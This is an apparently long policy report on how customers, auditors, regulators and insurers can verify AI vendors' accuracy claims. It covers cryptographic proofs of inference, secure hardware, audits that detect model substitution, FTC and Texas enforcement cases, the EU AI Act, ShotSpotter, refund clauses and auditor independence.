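Proofs take a lot of computation because the vendor has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds that AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. The computation needed to produce proofs for language models has fallen quickly, as Solberg (2026) shows in *Sable*, which compares his own proof system with Anthropic's FlashProve.

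| What the proof covers | Parameters in the model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction by a simple statistical model | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | Yes | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| One prediction by a small neural network | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | Yes | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| One image, classified by MobileNet-v2 | 0.4 to 3.5 million | About 8 seconds | Yes | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
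| 2,048 tokens, with zkLLM | 13 billion | 13 minutes | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| 4,096 tokens, with Sable | 32 billion | 93 seconds | No | Solberg |
| 1,024 tokens, with FlashProve | 400 billion, with 16 billion active per token | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Yes | Solberg |

The table gives only a rough comparison because the researchers used different hardware and proved different things. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to an audit by timing proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed score on text the auditor chose. For 512 tokens, the proof took 16 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, or about eight times as long for a model 104 times as large.

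The time and money these proofs require are manageable for a single audit. Proving 10,000 of the simple statistical model's predictions would take under two hours on one desktop computer. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 10,000 requests would cost about $640 and take one graphics processor 11 days. Proving every customer's answer is much harder to justify, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still classes such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

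The fastest systems have other limits. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak its weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text. It also doesn't check the random choices most chatbots make when picking words. This account of FlashProve comes from the designer of a competing system, although he also credits it with smaller proofs.

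Proofs also require a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of one 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Because the versions differ, the auditor has to test the whole-number version and the vendor has to serve it to customers for the proof to apply to the model in use.

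#### Proving a sample of the answers

A vendor can save most of the cost by proving only some answers. It records every answer and commits to the record, and the auditor then picks at random which answers the vendor must prove. If the vendor had used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. At Solberg's price, the checks would cost about $19. For the simple statistical model, Scaramuzza and colleagues found that proving one prediction in 1,000 cut the average time per prediction from roughly 600 milliseconds to 1.5.

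Sampling shows that the vendor generally uses the audited model, but it doesn't prove that the model produced any particular answer outside the sample. A student accused of cheating would want to know which version judged their essay. The vendor could agree to prove, on request, that the audited model produced any recorded answer. This would take little work if few people asked.

### Secure hardware

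Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded there. A customer can confirm that the audited model is running by comparing that statement with the commitment the auditor signed.

Running a model on secure hardware is much faster than proving its predictions. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite studies of image classifiers in which secure hardware took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computing, and customers could check the signed statement within milliseconds. Proving a prediction from their own simple statistical model took about 100,000 times as long as making it.

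With secure hardware, the customer has to trust the chip's maker. A design flaw or a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from physical signs such as timing or power use, could let an attacker read the model or fake its answers. A proof relies on mathematics instead and can still be checked years later. Secure hardware looks like the more practical choice at present for a busy commercial service. Proofs make more sense when the stakes are high and few answers need checking, or when the two sides can't agree on a chip they both trust.

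*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter cryptographic check, in which the customer verifies only selected parts of the calculation. It took milliseconds for a model with seven billion parameters, while zkLLM took 388 seconds. However, each check reveals some of the model's weights to the customer.

### Hiding the test queries

A vendor that can't tell which queries belong to the test has trouble treating them differently. Godinot and colleagues designed an audit of this kind for fairness gaps, which a vendor can easily hide if it knows the queries. If there are 400 test queries, split evenly between two groups, a vendor whose gap is one percentage point over the limit can pass by changing two answers.

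In the new design, the auditor and vendor agree on a larger set of candidate queries. The vendor answers them all and commits to the answers. The auditor then fetches a random selection through private information retrieval, which lets it read entries from a database without the vendor learning which ones. The auditor also plants a few queries whose genuine answers it already knows, perhaps from using the product as an ordinary customer. If the vendor has changed one of those answers, the auditor detects the change.

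Godinot and colleagues simulated a vendor trying to hide half of its fairness gap. On data about American defendants, with 50 planted queries, the chance of catching the vendor rose from 68% to 90% when the auditor hid the test queries. The chance roughly doubled for most of the other datasets and numbers of planted queries, but stayed below 3% on a set of social media posts in which the smaller group made up only 8%. Retrieving an answer took less than four seconds, even from a very large database.

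The 90% assumes a very cautious vendor that removes its whole gap because it doesn't know which answers will count. On the defendants' data, this means changing 156 of 2,778 answers. By a normal approximation, a vendor that accepts an 80% chance of passing could change only about 95, and the auditor would catch it about 75% of the time. Hiding the queries still helps against this vendor, but much less.

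The vendor also knows the candidate set and could correct its system's answers to every item in it. The set must therefore be large and typical of what customers submit. A vendor might pay experts to answer 400 legal questions by hand and pass the answers off as its software's, but it would struggle to do so for 100,000.

### Testing which model a service runs

Customers often have no commitment, proof or secure hardware to rely on. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run code. Providers usually price these services by the model they claim to use, so a reseller can make money by substituting a cheaper one, and the customer has only black-box access.

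Earlier methods compare the service's answers with those of the claimed model in one standard configuration. An honest provider may use a different configuration, because it can switch the model's reasoning mode, add instructions or use an official low-precision version without replacing the model. Lu and colleagues ran six existing methods on an honest service that had switched reasoning off, and three of them wrongly flagged the model as replaced every time. Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because the different configuration does change the model's behaviour.

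CertClaim starts with a list of permitted configurations. The auditor runs coding tasks on the genuine model in each one, then gives the service similar tasks. The auditor compares several kinds of evidence, including how the agent works through a task, how much text it produces and how it answers separate test questions. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if the evidence rules out every permitted configuration. A single configuration must fit all the evidence, so a substitute can't pass by matching one configuration in its working style and another in its answers.

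The researchers tested this in 18 settings, which combined eight claimed models with different agent software and tasks. CertClaim separated substitutes from honest services with an average AUC of 0.992, while no earlier method exceeded 0.77. They aimed for a false accusation rate of at most 5%, and no setting gave clear evidence of a higher one. The measured rate was 7.1% in one setting, but there were too few audits to rule out a true rate of 5%.

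CertClaim has several weak spots:

- It is less reliable when the provider blends the claimed model with a close relative. The AUC for such blends was 0.877.
- When a provider sent a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, one round of tasks caught it in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the claimed model.
- If a provider recognised half of the separate test questions and sent them to the genuine model, detection of one heavily compressed substitute fell to 15%.

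Providers can also learn to recognise an auditor's coding tasks. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits identified at least 99.6% of audits that used artificial tasks. When the auditor used real problems from the same software projects as other customers' requests, the classifier identified at most 1.1% of audits. Auditors should therefore take their tasks from real work.

The method requires a trustworthy example of the claimed model, either its public weights or the original developer's own service, so it is useful for checking resellers. If the developer quietly changes the model everywhere, the auditor can compare it only with records from before the change. A service that runs the right model may still fall short of its stated accuracy.

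### Monitoring after release

The simplest way to detect a later change is to regularly rerun the same private test cases. If a university keeps 500 labelled essays and runs them through the detector each month, a change in the score can't come from a harder or easier batch. A classifier normally returns the same result for the same essay, so any changed result means someone has altered the software, its settings or its threshold.

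Language models are harder to monitor because their answers vary between runs, so a drop in accuracy may be due to chance. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on engineering problems. A model that solved 23 of 25 problems could have had a true success rate anywhere from 75% to 98%, so the test couldn't rank the seven models that solved 22 or more. In another part of the study, two newer models beat their older versions at rejecting impossible problems, but only one of those differences reappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

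With a fixed sample, the tester can look at which answers changed as well as at the total. Suppose a legal research tool gets 450 of 500 questions right in January and 440 in February. The same drop could come about in different ways:

| | Right in January, wrong in February | Wrong in January, right in February | Chance of a split at least this uneven if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few answers changed | 12 | 2 | About 1% |
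| Many answers changed | 30 | 20 | About 20% |

The total falls by ten in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that the tool got worse. If the tool hasn't changed, right answers should turn wrong about as often as wrong answers turn right. A split of 12 to 2 would then be unlikely, while 30 to 20 could easily be luck.

Frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tool that never changes has a 46% chance of triggering at least one in a year. A customer should repeat the test before complaining to the vendor, or require stronger evidence of a change in each monthly test.

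A fixed sample also becomes less useful over time. The vendor receives the same questions every month and could tune the tool to them. The customer's work may also change, making the tool less accurate on current cases while its score on the old questions holds steady. The customer can address both problems by keeping part of the sample fixed and drawing the rest from recent work each month. If the score falls only on the recent cases, the customer's work has probably changed, or the vendor has tuned the tool to the fixed questions. If it falls on the fixed cases too, the tool itself has probably changed, and the vendor should say which version it is running.

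## Making a stated figure binding through law, contracts and insurance

A vendor whose product falls short of its stated figure can ignore a customer's complaint unless a law or a contract says otherwise. Advertising law lets governments act against figures that vendors can't support, and a few newer rules require vendors to state a figure. A contract can promise a refund if the product falls short of the figure, and an insurer may agree to cover the refund.

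### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company, sold marketers and other writers a detector of AI-written text for $49 a month and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 *Complaint*, the figure came from students in Norway who had built the detector's model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado ran no tests of its own and used the students' result for academic text to sell a detector for marketing copy written by any of several chatbots.

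The students' published results for non-academic text were much worse. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught, was only 53.2%. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it reported the sensitivity as 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half. The detector was still far less than 98% accurate, mainly because it missed AI text. The FTC also called the testing independent, but the students, who had no stake in Workado's sales, were testing their own model.

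Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3-0 in August 2025. The order bars the company from making any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines this as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit customers' likely use, and a record of how it kept training cases out of the test. The order gives only the FTC a right to see these records, though an outside tester would want them too.

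The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says Workado must post a statement of its supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its text still refers to one by title. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims already dealt with the problem.

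Workado paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that nobody has yet settled what counts as competent and reliable evidence for an AI product.

### A hallucination rate in Texas hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the software live patient data. The state's attorney general investigated, called the claim "likely inaccurate" and settled with the company in September 2024.

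The claim was hard to check because it depended on what Pieces counted as severe. The company told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that no industry-wide system existed for ranking such errors by risk, which is a good reason to publish the definition beside the number. Even with a definition, by the rule of three, a tester would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to support the claim, and hospitals were unlikely to do that themselves.

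The settlement lets Pieces either disclose the definition of any measure it advertises and the method behind it, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims, according to Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024). It would have been better to require both, because a hospital needs the definition to understand what a number means and the audit to check whether it is true. The settlement also entitles customers to whatever documents they reasonably need to monitor the software for patterns of inaccuracy, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A hospital could use these to measure the error rate on its own patients.

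The settlement lasts five years and includes no fine. Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its figure. The attorney general did not publish a competing error rate, so the dispute ended without anyone outside the company learning how often the software makes a serious mistake.

### Other cases, and silence as a way to comply

Regulators have also acted against vaguer claims. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, had no evidence that its accuracy was among the highest on the market or that its software had no racial or gender bias. The order against Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, bars unsupported claims about detection and false alarms. Everything-PR reports that it also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. The right to cancel probably helps a school whose scanner doesn't work as advertised more than the limits on advertising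 do.

In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The issue was whether the firms offered the service they described, which is easier to prove than an error rate.

All these cases began with a claim a vendor chose to make, so a vendor can comply by saying less. The order required Workado to tell its customers by email that it had stopped making its accuracy claims and wouldn't make new ones unless it could prove them. Its customers no longer have a misleading figure, but they still lack a correct one. American law also allows "puffery", praise too vague for anyone to take literally, which adds to the disadvantage candid vendors face. A duty to state a figure would remove that disadvantage.

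### The EU's AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. *Article 13* adds that the instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people. High-risk systems include those used for certain purposes in education, law enforcement and public services. The Act's list covers software that detects cheating during tests, so an essay detector might qualify if a university used it in examinations.

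None of this applies yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards meant to explain them weren't ready. The rules now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management.

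The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system does its job, so providers must choose and justify their own measures. Most providers will also assess their own compliance. The paper argues that the coming standards are unlikely to set acceptable error rates, because European standards bodies tend to avoid value judgments, such as how many missed melanomas are worth one fewer false alarm. It predicts that the standards will set procedures and leave those judgments to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the Act.

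A provider could therefore declare 80% sensitivity and argue that this is appropriate. Even so, buyers can compare the declared figure with others and regulators can test it, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or more. The greater weakness is that the instructions go to the organisation using the system, not to the people it is used to judge. The Act as adopted in 2024 partly makes up for this by requiring providers of many listed systems to upload their instructions to a public database, but it exempts systems used in law enforcement and migration, where an accused person may need the figure most.

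### Medical devices

Rules for medical products have required performance figures for much longer. American regulations on laboratory tests call for labelling that covers accuracy, precision (agreement between repeated tests), specificity and sensitivity, as appropriate, with a summary of the data behind them. The rules come close to requiring a complete stated figure for software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. Its labelling must summarise the performance tests, including diagnostic accuracy with its statistical uncertainty and results for relevant subgroups.

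These duties depend on the type of device. The labelling is also separate from the public summary that the FDA posts when it clears a product, which may explain some of the gaps that Lin and colleagues found in those summaries. A hospital that has bought the software may hold figures that a patient or a researcher can't easily find. The easiest improvement would be for the FDA to post the labelling too.

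### What platforms report about automated moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish error rates for the software that removes posts. The Act requires only "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". A later regulation, quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), specifies accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity) for automatically removed content, along with the method of calculation. The largest platforms must also break the indicators down by language. The first reports in the common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

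The results are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that YouTube reported a recall near zero for users' posts and near 100% for advertisements. Facebook and, to a lesser extent, Instagram also reported fairly low recall. Both platforms described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but they classified no decisions as fully automated in the separate notices that platforms file for each decision.

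Part of the trouble may lie in the phrase "recall for automatically removed content". Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break a platform's rules. Software removes 310 posts, of which 300 really broke the rules. Staff later remove another 200 offending posts, and nobody ever finds the other 500. The example is invented, and it gives a precision of 97% but three possible values for recall:

| Rule-breaking posts counted | Calculation | Recall |
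|---|---|---|
| Only those the software removed | 300 of 300 | 100% |
| All those the platform found | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| All those that users published | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |

Users can learn how much the software misses only from the last row, and calculating it requires a random sample of the posts that stayed up. Platforms could be using any of the three. Regulators should specify one and require the sample.

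TikTok reported 112 million removals and said automated systems had acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. TikTok also said 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. If that rate holds for all of them, its software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items. But the true error rate could be much higher if "confirmed" includes removals that users didn't appeal, since many people don't bother to appeal over a deleted comment.

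The Digital Services Act sets no minimum for any of these measures. A platform that reports poor recall still meets this reporting duty, so the figures lead to better moderation only if users, advertisers or regulators respond to them.

### ShotSpotter's guarantee

Buyers can set a minimum accuracy themselves in a contract. American cities rent ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire. Microphones pick up loud bangs, software estimates where each came from and whether it was a gunshot, and company staff review the recordings before alerting the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, once guaranteed 80% accuracy. Paul Greene, one of its forensic analysts, testified at a San Francisco trial in 2017 that the sales and marketing department had come up with that figure, not the engineers.

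A sales department can reasonably decide how much risk to accept, so a company whose system scored 92% in tests might guarantee only 80%. The guarantee is then the level below which the company is willing to pay, which may differ a lot from how well the system works. A buyer should ask for the test result as well.

The company later advertised 97% accuracy, a figure supported by a consultancy it had hired. Like Flock's nine-in-a-million figure, it relied on police to report errors, but officers who arrive at an empty street often can't tell whether someone fired a gun.

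City auditors counted differently. In 2021 Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or about 9%. In 2024 New York City's comptroller found that police confirmed shootings for between 8% and 20% of alerts in the months he sampled. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and couldn't settle the other 771. Those numbers support three accuracy rates:

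| Which alerts count as correct | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All except those judged unfounded | 893 of 940 | 95% |
| Confirmed shootings, ignoring unsettled alerts | 122 of 169 | 72% |
| Confirmed shootings only | 122 of 940 | 13% |

The company objects to the last method, with some justification. People who fire guns usually leave before the police arrive, and shell casings can roll into drains or stay inside a revolver. An alert without evidence could therefore be true or false, but the first method counts it as true. Because 82% of alerts were neither confirmed nor refuted, no one can tell from the records how accurate the system is.

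New York's contract with ShotSpotter set a target of 90%, and the comptroller found that the company met it in almost every borough. The target covered missed shootings but not unconfirmed alerts, so the company was meeting its obligations even while the city paid for officers to search hundreds of streets a month without finding a shooting.

### Writing the clause

A city or university can avoid this by choosing an error that someone can establish afterwards. For the essay detector, a clause might read:

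> Each October, a tester approved by both parties will run the current version of the detector, at its default threshold, on 1,000 essays that students wrote under supervision that year and 500 essays the tester generated with AI. If the detector flags 16 or more of the student essays, or fewer than 425 of the AI essays, the vendor will refund that year's fee of $40,000. After two failed tests in a row, the university may cancel the contract. Neither party may exclude an essay after seeing its result.

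Students wrote the 1,000 essays under supervision, so there is no need to argue over who wrote them, whereas New York's police and ShotSpotter might argue over whether a gun was fired. Including both kinds of essay stops the vendor from passing simply by raising the threshold.

**Measurement.** The clause allows 15 errors in 1,000, rather than the ten implied by the vendor's stated false positive rate of 1%, to leave room for chance variation. With a limit of ten, a vendor whose true rate was exactly 1% would have to pay in about 42% of years. It would either refuse the clause or protect itself by stating a worse figure. With a limit of 15, the same vendor would pay in about 5% of years, while one with a true rate of 2% would pay in about 85%. The higher limit gives the university less protection against a slightly inaccurate detector, but a good vendor can reasonably accept it.

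A refund is an easy remedy to calculate and avoids a lawsuit over damages, but it may be much smaller than the harm, since a wrongly accused student gets nothing from it. The university should make sure the contract doesn't limit it to a refund, and should have a person review each flag before it leads to an accusation.

The clause also has to cover updates to the detector. Otherwise, if the vendor changed the detector in November, the next test would be eleven months away. The university could reserve the right to require an extra test after any update, and pay for it if the detector passes.

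Most customers lack the bargaining power to get such terms. A small college that subscribes online has to accept the vendor's standard contract, which probably disclaims any warranty of accuracy. Groups of buyers have a better chance. Members of the GovAI Coalition, for example, could add a shared refund clause to the form they already send vendors.

### Warranties and insurance

A small vendor may be unable to risk refunding every customer at once, and insurers now sell cover for this. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered a product called aiSure since 2018. The vendor promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor for what it has to pay them if the system falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing AI models, introduced a warranty in 2023 that let customers recover licence fees if a product didn't perform as the vendor had said.

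An insurer has a strong reason to test the detector. Without its sensitivity requirement, the clause above would cost the vendor an average of about $2,000 a year (5% of $40,000) if the detector's true false positive rate is 1%, and about $34,000 if it is 2%. An insurer that can't tell the two detectors apart will lose money on the worse one or charge the better one's vendor far too much. Premiums that reflected the difference could also give buyers useful information, although buyers rarely see what premium a vendor pays.

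A performance policy that refunds fees doesn't compensate a patient hurt by a wrong summary, which requires liability insurance. In 2025 Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a liability policy for losses caused by chatbots and similar tools. Armilla gave the example that the policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It wouldn't pay merely because the chatbot made a mistake, so the customer still bears the cost of the errors expected at 95% accuracy.

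Ordinary business insurance may not cover an AI tool's mistakes. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A buyer should therefore check whether its liability policy still covers these mistakes before relying on a vendor's warranty for the rest.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. It has partnered with the American accountants' institute to offer the certificate alongside SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over security and related matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the offering because it includes technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in greater demand for it. Quarterly tests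 address the problem of products changing after an audit, but the certificate covers security and safeguards and doesn't include a figure for how often an agent gets a particular customer's work right.

An insurer's test can count as a third-party audit if it follows stated criteria. Insurers also have a stronger incentive to be accurate than a consultancy that the vendor pays a fixed fee, because they lose money on claims if their assessment is too generous. That incentive applies only up to the policy limit, and it rewards insurers for predicting the error rate, not for reducing it. For example, an insurer can profit from covering a detector that wrongly flags 5% of student essays if the vendor guarantees no more than 8%.

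Insurers also have little reason to publish their test results, which help them set prices that competitors can't match. Most of what outsiders know about these insurance products comes from the sellers, and there is little public evidence of how often any of the products has paid a claim. A buyer who hears that an AI product is insured should ask for the guaranteed figure, the test behind it and the events that trigger payment. If the vendor won't provide them, the buyer can conclude only that an insurer was willing to take the risk at some price.

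## Choosing the auditor and setting the terms

An insurer that trusts a bad product loses money, but an auditor who works for a fee usually doesn't. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can also hire a more lenient one next year.

Suppose the essay detector's vendor pays an auditor $20,000 a year and would otherwise keep the same firm for five more years. If a bad report has a 60% chance of ending the arrangement, it costs the auditor $60,000 on average. Suppose also that someone repeats one in ten of the auditor's tests and exposes any false pass. Honesty then pays better only if the penalty for a false pass is above $600,000:

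$$0.1 \times \text{penalty} > 0.6 \times 5 \times 20{,}000$$

The numbers are invented, and most auditors care about more than money. Repeating half the tests would lower the necessary penalty to $120,000. If the vendor couldn't drop the auditor, the auditor would lose nothing by failing the detector, and a small penalty would be enough.

A vendor can also get a flattering result from honest auditors. Suppose it hires five, and each tests the detector on a separate sample of 299 student essays and passes it only if no essay is flagged. A detector with a true false positive rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing one such audit, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of the five. The vendor can publish that pass and keep the failures confidential. It can also limit the audit's scope, for example to long essays by native speakers.

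In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants and hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. Accounts of the audit's findings conflicted, and Raji and colleagues take this as a sign that a company can distort a consultant's work if it controls publication. Employees are in an even weaker position. According to the same paper, Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked their critiques of large language models, which later became central to its products.

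### How other industries choose inspectors

Raji and colleagues compare audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They look at who or what decides an audit's target and scope, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor gets, what professional standards apply, and what has to happen after the audit. Arrangements differ a lot, even among systems that all count as third-party:

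| What the inspector checks | Who picks the inspector | Who pays | Who checks the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of American listed companies | A committee of the company's independent directors | The company | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) |
| American children's toys | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | An accreditation body and the consumer safety regulator |
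| American nursing homes | The state | The government | Federal inspectors, who recheck a sample |
| Factory pollution, in an Indian experiment | A random draw | A common fund | Engineers who repeat some of the measurements |

Financial auditing shows how much a country can change the rules for auditors while the audited company still pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, banned auditors from selling most other services to companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years.

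Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had engineers repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The economists made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

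Even an auditor with no stake in the result needs a specific standard to check against. Raji and colleagues warn that the standards for auditing companies' environmental and social records are so vague that a certificate can become "cheap talk". Nearly all the other systems they surveyed have specific standards, such as the federal rules for organic food.

### Assignment, funding and accreditation

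The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system for AI that is close to the Gujarat design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and fund the system with fees from companies that opt in. Developers would be unable to shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would still get work after giving an unfavorable report.

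The proposal's weak point is that participation is voluntary. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, much as LexisNexis withdrew from a comparison of legal AI tools before publication. Companies would need a reason to join, such as access to government contracts. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions expose federal agencies to more partisan influence, yet the clearinghouse would be under government oversight. A White House that wanted to punish or favour a developer might put pressure on whoever assigns the auditors.

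The credit-rating industry shows how hard it can be to enact a system that assigns auditors. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate those bonds. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign the agencies, but the final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the board.

Public funding would also give clients less influence over assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. The *Position Statement* from the European think tank interface calls for EU grants and competitions to build up the market, and for accreditation overseen by the EU's AI Office. Assessors would then depend on public budgets, which is a smaller problem when they audit private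 companies than when they audit a government's own software.

Accreditation mainly addresses competence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems. A university can use a certificate to check that an auditor knows how to calculate a confidence interval, but an accredited auditor may still have a conflict of interest if it wants the vendor's business next year. Accreditation helps with that conflict only if the accrediting body rechecks audits and can withdraw the certificate.

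In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose such a body for the most capable AI systems, modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors, and require waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor, but don't settle on one in their main recommendations. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, so they have a stake in demand for audits as well as expertise in them.

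### Four levels of assurance

Independent audits can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at higher levels rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company, while those at lower levels can draw conclusions mainly about one system.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The paper recommends it as a starting point for advanced AI in general.
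- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusion.

The same idea is useful for an accuracy figure. An auditor who checks the detector's answers against a cryptographic commitment relies less on trust than one who accepts them as sent. Both might report a false positive rate of 1%, so the report should state the auditor's assumptions. Brundage and colleagues also propose that a finding lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true.

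### Disclosure, publication and liability

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says a leading AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The letter doesn't rule out a flat fee. It also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report, and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

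Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and then starts an organisation that evaluates the company. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's fear of being refused access for the next evaluation.

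Because of these gaps, a conflict could go unnoticed, but they aren't evidence that one has biased any particular evaluation. Closing all of them would be difficult, because many of the people who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that make them. Requiring evaluators to disclose past jobs, current offers and major donors would take little effort and wouldn't exclude anyone. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and most readers can't tell how much to discount a finding because of it.

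An auditor's fear of losing access is easier to deal with when the product is on public sale. A tester who can buy the essay detector like any other customer doesn't need the vendor to invite them back, provided the contract allows testing.

The open letter would let a company redact a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and would set a time limit on the redaction process. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They would send the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

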